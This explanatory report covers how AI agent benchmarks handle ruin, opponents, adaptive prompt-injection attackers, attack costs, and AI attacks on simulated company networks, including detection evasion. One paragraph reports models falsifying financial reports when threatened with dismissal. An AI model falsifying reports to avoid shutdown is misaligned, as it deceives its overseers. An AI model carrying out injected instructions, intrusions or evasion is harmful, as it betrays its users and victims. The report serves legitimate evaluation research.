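| 0.1% | 97.0% | 90.5% | 69.4% |
| 0.5% | 86.0% | 60.6% | 16.0% |
| 1% | 74.0% | 36.6% | 2.6% |

An agent with a 0.1% daily risk of a fatal mistake and one with a 0.5% risk look much alike in a month-long test, where 97% and 86% of runs survive. After a year, the figures are 69% and 16%, so long runs reveal differences in reliability that are hard to see in short ones. Long runs also set a high standard, since an agent that survives the year 95% of the time needs a daily risk of about 0.014%, or one fatal mistake in roughly 7,100 days.

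Real risks are seldom constant. A new business is usually in most danger early, when it has paid for stock and sold little of it. In 49 of the 90 runs by Fan and colleagues, the cash balance reached its lowest point in January, the first month. Two runs by GPT-5.5 went bankrupt on day 17, before any revenue had arrived. When the risk changes, the chance of surviving *t* days is the product of the chances of surviving each day, (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*ₜ). Raising the one-year survival rate to the tenth power is therefore a poor way to predict ten-year survival, because an agent that has built up a large reserve may be far safer in its second year than in its first.

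### What averages hide

Suppose four runs of an agent end at $15,000 and the fifth at $50. The arithmetic mean is (4 × 15,000 + 50) / 5 = $12,010, an amount that none of the five runs came close to. The geometric mean multiplies the results and takes the fifth root:

(15,000⁴ × 50)^(1/5) ≈ $4,790

An agent that ends all five runs at $8,000 has an arithmetic and a geometric mean of $8,000. It ranks below the first agent by arithmetic mean but above it by geometric mean.

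The arithmetic mean suits an owner who operates many machines at once and pools the money. A hundred machines run by the first agent would bring in about $1.2 million, and the 20 or so failures would be a cost of doing business. The geometric mean suits someone who stakes the proceeds of each run on the next. Four of the results multiply the starting $500 by 30, and the fifth multiplies it by 0.1. If all five happened in a row, the money would grow by a factor of 30⁴ × 0.1 = 81,000, or about 9.6 per run, and 9.6 times $500 is roughly the geometric mean. The arithmetic mean would suggest growth by a factor of 24 per run. (One vending machine could not absorb so much money, but an investment fund might.)

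The geometric mean, however, depends too heavily on how close to zero a failed run ends. If the bad run finishes with one cent instead of $50, the geometric mean falls from $4,790 to about $870, although the business has failed either way. If it finishes with exactly zero, the mean is zero. Andon Labs lets readers of its leaderboard switch between the two means. *CEO Arena* (2026), which has agents run competing companies, ranks them by mean score and reports the bankruptcy rate beside it. The mean and bankruptcy rate together are easier to interpret than either type of mean alone.

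GPT-5.5 came third of 18 models in E-Commerce Bench, with average final assets of ¥702,000, even though two of its five runs went bankrupt. Claude Opus 4.8 came fourth with ¥498,000 and had no bankruptcies. Someone entrusting their only business to an agent might reasonably prefer Opus 4.8.

Reporting the best run hides even more. The main chart by Chen and colleagues shows each model's best run out of three, and GPT-5.6 Sol ranks second with $11.3 million. The accompanying table shows that its other two runs went bankrupt at around day 190. An agent that succeeds only a third of the time has a 70% chance of at least one success in three attempts.

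### Why rare ruin is hard to measure

If the true rate of ruin is *p*, the chance of seeing no ruin in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For five runs, this gives a bound of about 45%. An agent that fails almost half the time could therefore get through the usual five runs without a failure, so a result of "0 of 5" shows only that the failure rate is probably no higher than 45%. Lowering the bound to 10% takes 29 runs without a failure, 5% takes 59 and 1% takes 299. For large *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n*.

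Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the fees for one simulated year at $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, 299 runs would cost about $31,000 with Sol and $242,000 with Astra. Andon Labs ran each new model six times, which lowers the bound only to 39%.

Comparing two agents is no easier. If two equally safe agents get five runs each and two of the ten runs end in ruin, both failures will belong to the same agent 44% of the time. A result of 0 out of 5 against 2 out of 5 is therefore weak evidence that one agent is safer. Fan and colleagues found ten bankruptcies in 90 runs, all from four of the 18 models. Qwen3.5-Plus went bankrupt in four of its five runs, which strongly suggests that it is unreliable. The results don't settle how the other three models that went bankrupt compare with those that never did.

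The formula also assumes that the runs are a fair sample of the conditions the agent will meet. Fan and colleagues gave all their agents the same simulated year, with the same suppliers and market events, and Chen and colleagues used one random seed for all runs. Their repeated runs show how much an agent's choices vary. A model that survives the simulated year every time could still fail in a year with a different sequence of market events. *CEO Arena* covers more conditions by spreading its 24 runs per agent over three seeds and eight line-ups of competitors, although runs that share a seed are not fully independent.

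### Wasted data and timid agents

One objection to ending a run at bankruptcy is that it loses data. Grok 4.20 went bankrupt in all three of its CEO-Bench runs after an average of 36 days, so there is no data on how it would have managed the other 464. The missing data can also bias other measurements. Fan and colleagues measure learning by whether an agent gets a better price when it reorders an item from the same supplier. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt in two runs before placing a repeat order, so its learning score comes only from the three runs that went well.

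Partial scores recover some of this information. The simplest is the number of days survived. Another is drawdown, the largest fall from a peak, which Fan and colleagues express as a fraction of that peak. A business that loses 60% of its assets and then recovers has come close to failure, but its final balance won't show it. Five models in E-Commerce Bench had average drawdowns above 50%, including all four that ever went bankrupt. Part of that overlap is automatic, since a bankruptcy is itself a large fall.

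A badly chosen partial score can make a failed run look better than it was. *Procedural Graphs* (2026) describes EnterpriseArena, in which an agent manages a lender's finances for up to 132 months. The score is an average over the months before the run ends, so a bankrupt run can still score above zero. In a hypothetical example, one agent earns 10 points a month for 30 months and then goes bankrupt, while another earns 5 points a month for the full term. The first averages 10 and the second averages 5. Dividing both totals by 132, which counts the months after bankruptcy as zero, changes the scores to 2.3 and 5.

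Designers can also save the state of the simulator, along with the agent's notes and history, and restart from there. If an agent always fails in the first month, they can start it in month six of a healthy business to see how it handles later problems. Saved states also reduce the computation needed to study rare ruin. Suppose 18 of 20 runs survive the first half of a year, and 36 of 40 restarts from those survivors reach the end. The estimated chance of surviving the year is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and the designer has run 40 second halves but only 20 first halves. Restarts from the same saved state share a history, so they provide less information than the same number of fresh runs. Designers should hide the possibility of a restart from the agent, which would otherwise have less reason to avoid ruin.

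A third remedy is to keep the average as the main score and report the worst run beside it, as Backlund and Petersson did in 2025. Their human player came third on average net worth, behind Sonnet and o3-mini, but first on worst result. They point out that this comparison favours the human, who played only once. The more often an agent plays, the worse its worst run is likely to be. A failure with a 10% chance per run occurs at least once in 41% of five-run tests and 88% of twenty-run tests. Worst runs are therefore comparable only between agents with the same number of runs.

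The other objection is that penalizing ruin rewards timid play, and there is some evidence of a trade-off between safety and growth. Three models in E-Commerce Bench always kept more than ¥15,000 in the bank, and they finished sixth, tenth and eleventh. The two biggest earners held the smallest average reserves of all the models that never went bankrupt. In CEO-Bench, Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 survived all three runs, but even their best runs ended with $365,000, $75,000 and $44,000 of the original $1 million.

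Whether a benchmark rewards caution depends on how it scores agents. A ranking by days survived would put those three models first. A ranking by average final cash, with each bankruptcy counted as zero, would put GPT-5.6 Sol far ahead of them with about $3.8 million. Using the average can even encourage gambling, because an agent with a 70% chance of making $15,000 and a 30% chance of losing everything averages $10,500 and beats one that reliably makes $10,000. Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly chose to spend less, wait and protect its cash, but it still went bankrupt in one of its three runs. Chen and colleagues also tested a fixed set of rules, which they had tuned by trying many variants in the simulator. It ended with $15.8 million, more than any model, so large profits were possible without bold new decisions every week.

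A do-nothing baseline shows whether a test favours inaction. In E-Commerce Bench, an agent that never opened a shop would have avoided the shop fees and kept its ¥100,000, more than three of the models had at the end. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has agents start businesses with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 businesses lost money and that GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with no sales and an average loss of $89, so an agent that spent nothing would have beaten it. A recurring charge like the Vending-Bench fee removes the advantage of doing nothing if the run is long enough for the charge to use up the starting money.

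The threat of ruin can also affect an agent's honesty. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) had four models act as a company's financial manager and warned them that consecutive losses would lead to their dismissal. No model faked a report for the first two years of accounts. For the third year, Gemini and Qwen3 did so in 40% of trials and DeepSeek in 60%, while GLM never did. Designers who warn their agents about ruin should publish the exact wording, because the warning may change what the test measures.

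## Choosing and building the opponents

An agent's chance of ruin also depends on its opponents. Designers can choose anything from a script that plays the same way every time to an attacker that reads the agent's replies and tries again. Stronger opponents test the agent more thoroughly, but they tend to cost more and make results harder to repeat.

| Opponent | Cost | Repeatability | How it goes wrong |
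|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Almost nothing | Exact | It never looks for a weakness, and agents can learn it by heart |
| Character played by a model | Extra model calls at every turn | Good with a saved copy of the model, poor if a provider can change it | Agents profit from one model's quirks |
| Ladder of human-written programs | Cheap opponents, but long runs | Exact, apart from chance in the games | One awkward opponent can end the climb |
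| Other contestants | Grows with the square of the field | Lost when the field changes | A weak field flatters its winner |
| Attacker that adapts | Many attempts for each result | Moderate | A weak attacker makes the agent look safe |

### Scripts and model-played characters

*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) tests customer-service agents with 100 scripted messages. In each message, a customer tries to talk the agent into a refund or another concession that company policy forbids. Five models answered every message, and two of them also judged the answers. The test needs only 500 replies, and anyone can repeat it on newer models. But it counts only the agent's first reply, and the scripted customer can't rephrase a refused request as real customers often do.

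A longer list of attacks gives wider coverage, but the attacks still don't change in response to the model under test. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025), for example, bases a security benchmark on 194,331 different crowdsourced attacks and tests 31 models with it.

Scripts also shape what an agent learns if it can practise against them. In *TextCraft* (2026), a text-based strategy game, OpenAI's Luna model played 24 practice games and distilled them into a handbook, which it then used in 80 games against eight language models. Luna won 63 of the 80 after practising against a defensive script, 23 after practising against a script that concentrated on its economy, and 19 after practising against a random one. Practising against a mixture of all four scripts led to 50 wins, so variety helped less than one well-chosen opponent. Each handbook described how to counter whatever the practice opponent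 had fielded, and only some of those counters worked against other opponents.

Bargaining with a dishonest supplier, as in Vending-Bench 2, requires an opponent that can answer whatever the agent writes. A second model can do this, but the agent's score then depends partly on how that model tends to behave. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes training a small agent, built on a 7-billion-parameter model, against a frozen copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B in a negotiation game. The small agent's reward rose throughout training while the large model's fell. Training against GPT-5 nano had a similar result. If developers tune their agents on a benchmark where a model plays the opponent, rising scores may partly reflect skill at exploiting that particular opponent.

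The same researchers also used a training method called Advantage Alignment to produce an opponent that behaves much like tit for tat. A new agent trained against this opponent could not exploit it and learned to cooperate, because cooperation was the best response.

### How CodeClash works

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) has language models write programs that fight each other in tournaments of 15 rounds. Each round starts with an *edit phase*, in which each agent has up to 30 turns to change its own program. In each turn, it writes a short thought, issues a command (to open a file or run a test, for example) and sees the output. In the *competition phase* that follows, the arena runs the programs against each other many times, and the program with the higher score wins the round. A program that doesn't work loses automatically. The agent that wins more rounds wins the tournament.

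Agents have no memory of earlier edit phases. The arena copies the logs of the latest games into each agent's folder, and an agent can keep other information only by writing it there. The agents can't see each other's code.

Yang and colleagues tested eight models in six arenas, including Core War, poker and a tank battle. Each of the 28 pairs of models played ten tournaments per arena, for a total of 1,680 tournaments and 25,200 rounds. Tournaments averaged 75 minutes, which adds up to about 2,100 hours of play. Testing a ninth model in the same way would take another 480 tournaments, or 600 hours.

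Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished first with a rating of 1389, followed by GPT-5 with 1360 and o3 with 1343. Qwen3 Coder came last with 952. The order varied a lot by arena, and Sonnet 4.5 was only fourth at poker. In March 2026 the CodeClash website still listed the same eight models in the same order, with Sonnet 4.5 at 1385. Its results date from November 2025, so they include none of the models that now lead other benchmarks. *Coaching Qwen3 Coder 30B to Think Like a CodeClash Arena Agent* (2026) used the recorded tournaments in experiments on coaching a smaller model.

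### A ladder of human-written programs

Yang and colleagues also tested agents against opponents that never change. They collected 58 human-written programs for RobotRumble, a game of fighting robots, and 264 for Core War. They ranked the programs in each set by running each one against all the others. For Core War this meant 34,716 pairings of 4,000 battles each, but the battles take little compute because no language model runs during them.

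An agent starts at the bottom of the ladder with a copy of the weakest program. It plays seven rounds against each opponent, editing its code before each round, and moves up if it wins enough of them, including the last. Its score is the rank of the highest opponent it defeats in the best of five runs.

| Model | RobotRumble ladder (58 programs) | RobotRumble rating against other models | Core War ladder (264 programs) | Core War rating against other models |
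|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 57 | 1092 | 260 | 926 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 | 1044 | 233 | 1043 |
| GPT-5 | 51 | 1293 | 201 | 1199 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43 | 1423 | 205 | 1641 |

The paper's appendix ranks the programs from weakest to strongest, the reverse of most leaderboards, so rank 57 of 58 is one step below the top. By this ranking, GPT-5 mini beat all but one of the human programs in RobotRumble and all but four in Core War. The main text nevertheless describes a "substantial gap" between models and human experts.

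A second puzzle is that Yang and colleagues describe the ladder results as broadly consistent with their main leaderboard, but by the appendix's definition the order of the four models is nearly reversed in both arenas. Both puzzles would disappear if the ranks started from the strongest program, but that reading contradicts the appendix and the statement that GPT-5 mini's result is the best. The paper also says that Sonnet 4.5 won no rounds against one expert's program. This doesn't show which reading is right, because an agent could beat forty programs and still lose every round to a very strong one. The project has published its ranked lists and scripts, so a few matches should settle the question. Until someone runs them, the ladder is poor evidence about how these models compare with human programmers.

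The paper is also unclear about how many rounds an agent must win. The main text requires a majority, four of the seven, but the formula in the appendix requires only three. An agent with an even chance in every round would advance 33% of the time if it needed four wins and 45% if it needed three.

A ladder gives a fixed scale, and only one side has to call a model. It is still slow, since an agent that passes 205 opponents plays at least 1,435 rounds per run. It also magnifies bad luck, because a run ends at the first opponent the agent fails to pass. Most runs ended because the agent lost the last round against an opponent, rather than most of the seven rounds. The opponent programs are also public, so a model may have seen some of them in training.

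### Contestants as opponents

An opponent that is another contestant can respond to what an agent does, and in CodeClash few agents coped well with this. Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall but less than a third of those that followed a loss. o3 won 65% overall and 26% after a loss. After five losses in a row, Sonnet 4.5 won less than 15% of the time and every other model less than 10%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models fail to reconsider their strategies.

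These rates are weaker evidence than they look, because an agent that never adapts would show much the same pattern. Suppose such an agent's program wins 95% of rounds in 70% of its tournaments and 15% of rounds in the rest. Its overall win rate is 71%, like that of Sonnet 4.5. After a loss, it wins the next round only 25% of the time, because most of its losses come in tournaments where it is outclassed. After five losses in a row, it wins the next round 15% of the time.

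The records of what agents did between rounds support the conclusion better. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 review these records and checked its verdicts against those of three people on 100 samples. GPT-5 and the people agreed on 88% to 94% of the samples, depending on the question. For every model outside the Claude family, more than 65% of rounds contained edits with no basis in the logs or in any test. Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about one in five. In BattleSnake, a survival game, Sonnet 4.5 gave an unsupported reason for a loss in 46% of rounds.

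Letting agents read the opponent's code made little difference. In additional Core War tournaments, three models received a copy of their opponent's program from the previous round. GPT-5's share of rounds won rose by 7.8 points to 74.6%, while Sonnet 4.5's fell by 1.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 5.5. But GPT-5 opened the copy in only 12.8% of rounds, compared with 99.3% for Sonnet 4.5. Each model played only 20 tournaments, and the same side tends to keep winning within a tournament, so changes of this size could easily be due to luck.

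Results become less stable with more players, so a designer who wants many-sided contests should plan to run more of them. The winner changed from one round to the next 18.2% of the time with two players, and 48.4% of the time when six played Core War together. Some of that increase is automatic, because winners picked at random would change 50% of the time with two players and 83% with six. But the six-player games were also more open, since the winner changed at 58% of the rate expected by chance, compared with 36% for two players. Winners took 78.0% of the points with two players and 28.6% with six, which is about 1.6 and 1.7 times an equal share.

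Contestants have a great advantage over scripts and ladders because they improve as models do. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), coding agents set repair tasks for each other. GPT-5.5 repaired 98.3% of the defects it reviewed, and a fixed test with scores that high would be almost useless for telling future models apart. But within one family of models, a fixed solver failed far more often on tasks from the newest version than on tasks from older ones. After the 11 participants had played 1,500 turns, five matches were enough to rank a newcomer.

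### Exploitability

Winning against the current field does not show that an agent is hard to beat. *Exploitability* measures how much an opponent could gain if it knew the agent's strategy and played the best response to it. In a two-player zero-sum game,

expl(σ) = max_b *u*(*b*, σ) − *v*

where σ is the agent's fixed strategy, *b* is any strategy the opponent could use, *u* is the opponent's average payoff, and *v* is what the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly.

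In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, *v* is zero. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25. Always playing rock gains nothing and always playing scissors loses 0.25, so paper is the best reply and the player's exploitability is 0.25. A player who picks each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero. One who always plays paper has an exploitability of 1, the maximum, because scissors beats it every time.

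The player who always chooses paper would win a league against ten of the rock-lovers and one player who always chooses scissors, even though its strategy is the most exploitable in the game and the scissors player beats it every time. Over one game against each opponent, it can expect 0.25 points from each rock-lover and −1 from the scissors player, for a total of 1.5. The rock-lovers would average zero and the scissors player −1.5. A player who chose at random would also average zero and finish well behind. Ratings reward agents for exploiting the opponents in the field, and an opponent that could exploit those agents may not have entered yet.

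Current models are quite exploitable in games of this type. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on a game in which one player tries to match the other's choice and the other tries to avoid a match. In one version, the matcher earns $80 for a match on the first option, $20 for a match on the second and $10 for a mismatch. The other player earns $20 for a mismatch and $10 for a match. In equilibrium, the matcher picks each option half the time and averages $18.75. When the models reasoned before answering, they picked the $80 option 95% to 99.7% of the time. In an older experiment, 96% of people picked it too. An opponent who expects this will always choose the second option, and a matcher who picks the first option 95% of the time then averages $10.50.

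Averages can hide how predictable a model is. When both matches had the same payoff, the models nearly always picked whichever option the prompt listed first. Foster had varied the order, so the totals came out close to half and half, as they would for a perfect randomiser. An opponent who knew the order could have predicted almost every choice. A random-number tool helped the models a lot when Foster told them what probabilities to use, but most remained exploitable when they had to choose their own strategy. Foster also points out that many people may delegate decisions to the same model, so what an opponent learns from one copy may work on the others.

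Exploitability can't be computed exactly in a game as complicated as running a business, but researchers can estimate it by freezing the agent and training an opponent to beat it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) did this for Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The frozen Solly is effectively part of the simulator, so training its opponent becomes an ordinary single-player problem. This estimate is only a lower bound, because a longer or better search might find a bigger weakness.

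### Attackers that learn from replies

Security benchmarks do a rough version of this search when they let an attacker study the agent's replies. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, built one for the machine-learning conference ICML. A defending model does an office task, such as assessing a supplier or drafting replies to customers. An attacking model controls one piece of text that the defender has to read, and uses it to try to make the defender break a rule. A program checks the defender's output for the violation. If it finds none, the attacker sees the reply and tries again, up to 15 times. The defender remembers nothing from earlier attempts.

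Three models played both roles in 21 scenarios, for a total of 945 battles. The success rate depended heavily on how many attempts counted.

| Attempts allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test that scored only the first attempt would have found all three models almost perfectly safe. The rates were still rising at the fifteenth attempt, where Jain and colleagues stopped to save computation. (The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a slightly higher range after 15 attempts, 8.3% to 19.0%.)

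Some of the increase would happen without learning, since 15 attempts offer more chances than one. Across all three defenders, the first attempt succeeded 0.3% of the time. Fifteen independent attempts at that rate would succeed in just under 5% of battles, but the actual figure was 11.4%. In a more direct, controlled comparison, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies to them succeeded in 13 of 36 battles, while attackers with the same number of attempts but no access to that history succeeded in none.

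The choice of attacker matters about as much as the choice of defender. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 16.8% of its battles as attacker, compared with 12.1% for Gemini and 5.4% for GPT-5.4. Testing with GPT-5.4 alone would have made every defender look safer than it was. Jain and colleagues note that an attacking model may also refuse to write some attacks that a human opponent would write. Together, the three attackers found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, at three times the cost.

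Models with similar overall rates can also have different weaknesses. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar totals, but in a repeat of one scenario about guarding a previous user's password, Opus failed in 30 of 60 battles and GPT-5.4 in 6. In a scenario about forged authority, Gemini failed in 26 of 60 and Opus in none. When a paragraph was added to the defender's instructions telling it to trust the original material over later additions that contradict it, the attack success rate across six scenarios fell from 41% to 26%. The added paragraph stopped all the forged-authority attacks but did not help protect the password.

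Adaptive tests are expensive to run and hard to repeat exactly. The 945 battles took about 26,000 model calls, and providers can change a model at any time. Saving successful attacks makes the test repeatable but biases it. When Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attack sequences, the attacks worked 67% of the time against the model they had been developed on and 12% against the other two. Testing with saved attacks therefore gives a new model an unfair advantage over the models used to develop them.

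Any such benchmark also needs to check that the defender still does its job, because an agent can block every attack by refusing every request. In a competition that Jain and colleagues ran on the same platform, the median team's defender gave helpful answers to 96.6% of ordinary requests on the first try.

People are the most inventive attackers. *Security challenges in AI agent deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, reports on a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to violate their policies in 44 realistic scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.3%. If every attempt had an independent 3.3% chance, an attacker would succeed at least once 29% of the time within 10 attempts and 97% of the time within 100. This fits the finding that nearly all the agents broke most of their policies within 10 to 100 queries. Such a competition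 can't be repeated for every new model, so Zou and colleagues turned its strongest attacks into a fixed benchmark. They found that attacks transferred well between models, unlike most of those that Jain and colleagues replayed. Selecting the strongest attacks probably explains part of the difference.

### What an attack costs

Success rates are hard to interpret unless readers also know how hard the attacker tried. *ACE* (zachdotai, 2026) describes a benchmark from the company Fabraix that instead reports the Adversarial Cost to Exploit, the average dollar value of the tokens an automated attacker has to spend to break an agent. The April 2026 test compared six inexpensive models in the same set-up. Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $10.21 to break, GPT-5.4 Nano cost $1.15, and the other four cost less than $1 each. The makers call this early work and expect their method to change.

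If each attempt has a price, we can calculate whether an attack is worthwhile. An attacker who pays *c* per attempt and succeeds with probability *p* spends an average of *c*/*p* per success. At 5 cents an attempt and a 2% success rate, that is $2.50, so robbing an agent is worthwhile only if it controls more than that.

The measure becomes unreliable when some attacks never succeed. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) notes that the spending needed to reach a fixed score is finite only if the system can reach that score. Suppose an attacker gives up on a run after spending $20, and six of ten runs succeed at an average cost of $8. Including the four failures, the attacker spent $128, or about $21 per success. Designers should therefore publish the spending limit and the number of failures alongside the average.

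The price of a first successful attack can also make an agent look better protected than it is. Someone who pays $10 to discover an attack can reuse it on other copies of the same agent for almost nothing. When Jain and colleagues replayed attacks this way, two thirds of the repeats worked.

Researchers can also compare the attacker's gains with the costs. In a project that Anthropic describes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 searched 2,849 recently deployed smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. In simulation, they produced exploits worth $3,694. Running GPT-5 cost $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract, so it would barely have broken even. If the model's price halved, the same exploits would be worth more than twice what they cost to find.

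## Testing agents on simulated networks with and without defenders

Breaking into a company's network takes many more steps than exploiting a single smart contract, and someone may notice the intruder. Researchers test agents on this task in a *cyber range*, a simulated company network where attacks are supposed to do no harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has built several.

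### Why a network suits this kind of test

AISI began with capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, from a vulnerable computer. These are easy to mark because a program can check whether the agent returned the right text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that they were not enough because most involve a handful of computers that can all connect to each other, with few false leads and nobody monitoring them. A cyber range is a simulated network that firewalls divide into sections. A document in one section may help with another, and there are many false leads.

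An attacking agent has limited time, computation and access. It starts with few or no passwords, and each one it gains opens up more of the network. Stealth is also a resource, because a hasty search may save hours but attract attention. Defenders who notice the agent may remove it from one machine, which sets it back, or shut it out altogether, which ends the attack. Ghanem would check an agent's ability to avoid detection before almost anything else. But stealth is scarce only if something in the range reacts to the agent, and most ranges so far contain little that does.

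### AISI's results in 2026

Ranges were still difficult for agents in 2025. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), the best agents solved half of the range challenges.

AISI's smaller range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a weakly protected company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the first complete solution, in April 2026. Mythos Preview finished three of its ten runs and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished six of ten. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do at least that much better by chance about 18% of the time. The newer version also finished three of ten runs on a second range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier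 version had never completed.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive research. Unlike The Last Ones, where the designers planted a weak route for the attacker to find, Zero Energy has no planted route and follows many standard security practices. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

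GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, after an unrelated fault cut short its twelfth. Twelve successes in a row imply a true success rate of at least 78%, at 95% confidence. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Headlines such as *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) refer to the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

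For these tests, AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking, so the results describe what the models can do rather than what the public can get them to do. The machines on the range had automatic protection, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them. Because of a setup error, the agents also started with more access than AISI had intended. They had no login details but effectively began with a foothold inside the network.

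An attack from outside succeeds only if the agent gets in and then takes over what it was after:

P(success) = P(entry) × P(takeover | entry)

The setup error made the first factor close to 1, so Zero Energy mostly measured the second. If an agent could get into only one in five such networks but always took over those it entered, its overall success rate would be 20%. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

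Other conditions may have held the agents back. They had no internet access or human help, and AISI thinks that better tools or a larger budget could improve their results. The small network offered fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of what the models can do in a range like this one, but active defenders could push their success rate below that floor.

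### What an undefended range cannot show

A slow attack on a network without defenders only uses more computation, but when there are defenders, every additional hour gives them another chance to catch the agent. If they have a constant chance of noticing the agent each hour, and being noticed ends the run, the formula for surviving a year in business also gives the chance of completing an attack unnoticed.

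| Chance of detection per hour | Unnoticed for 15.4 hours (GPT-6.2 Astra's median) | Unnoticed for 42.6 hours (GPT-6 Astra's median) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86% | 65% |
| 5% | 45% | 11% |
| 10% | 20% | 1% |

Both models have a perfect record on Zero Energy, but at a 5% hourly risk of being caught, one would finish undetected about four times as often as the other. The real figures could be quite different, because an agent that knew it had to stay hidden might work more slowly, and a faster agent might be easier to spot. AISI did not penalize the agents in its April tests for actions that would set off an alarm, so those results don't show how careful the agents could have been.

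Skill at attacking and skill at evading detection don't necessarily improve together. Irregular, a company that tests the security skills of AI models, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evasion, up from 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. AISI describes its Zero Energy range as hardened too, but there is no common scale for hardness, and AISI cannot say how much harder Zero Energy is than its earlier ranges.

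A simulated network with a perfect defender would be as unrealistic as one with no defender. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes exercises in which human attackers from the US cybersecurity agency tested two real organisations. The attackers gained extensive control of both networks, and only one security team detected and contained the first intrusion.

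### What a live defender adds

A live defender can detect the attacker, evict it from machines it has taken over, and change the network by replacing passwords, closing connections or setting up decoys. The attacker then has to notice that its knowledge of the network is out of date and adapt.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of AI defenders by running the same attacks with and without them. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked two simulated networks in one-hour runs. The defender, also Opus 4.6 in the results below, protected either a single machine or the whole network.

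| Defence | Flags taken, 6 machines | Defender's cost | Flags taken, 30 machines | Defender's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | – | 20 of 30 | – |
| One defender on one machine | 4 of 6 | $10.39 | 18 to 21 of 30 | $1.85 to $2.30 |
| A separate defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | $11 | 0 of 30 | $63 |
| One defender controlling every machine | 0 of 6 | $2.81 | 0 of 30 | $1.31 |

Guarding a single machine made little difference in the larger network, because the attacker had many equivalent machines to choose from. The attacker took 21 flags with a defender on one employee's computer and 20 with no defender, so differences of one or two flags are probably due to chance. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues nevertheless credit that defender with preventing 30% of the captures, because they count every flag the attacker failed to take. The undefended network would score 33% by that measure,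 so a fair measure has to subtract the flags the attacker would have missed anyway.

Defending every machine stopped the attacker completely, mostly because the defenders acted first. They finished their initial protective work in 3 to 15 minutes, while an attacker facing no defender needed 22 to 29 minutes to take its first flag. In these cases the contest tested how quickly an agent can secure a network it already knows, but hardly tested its ability to find and remove an intruder.

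Harder scenarios on commercial training ranges produced mixed results. The defender had a 30-minute head start, administrator passwords and full knowledge of the network. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took none of the 16 machines, compared with all of them when there was no defender. In a company network defended by Opus 4.6, the attacker still got through, but it took 45% fewer machines and progressed at a third of the speed. When a smaller model, alias2-mini, defended the company network, it noticed the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 had. The attacker still took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender, because alias2-mini failed to replace passwords and locked itself out.

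These results are also getting old. Opus 4.6 could not finish even The Last Ones, so we can't infer from its failures against defenders how well GPT-6.2 Astra would do.

### The price of false alarms

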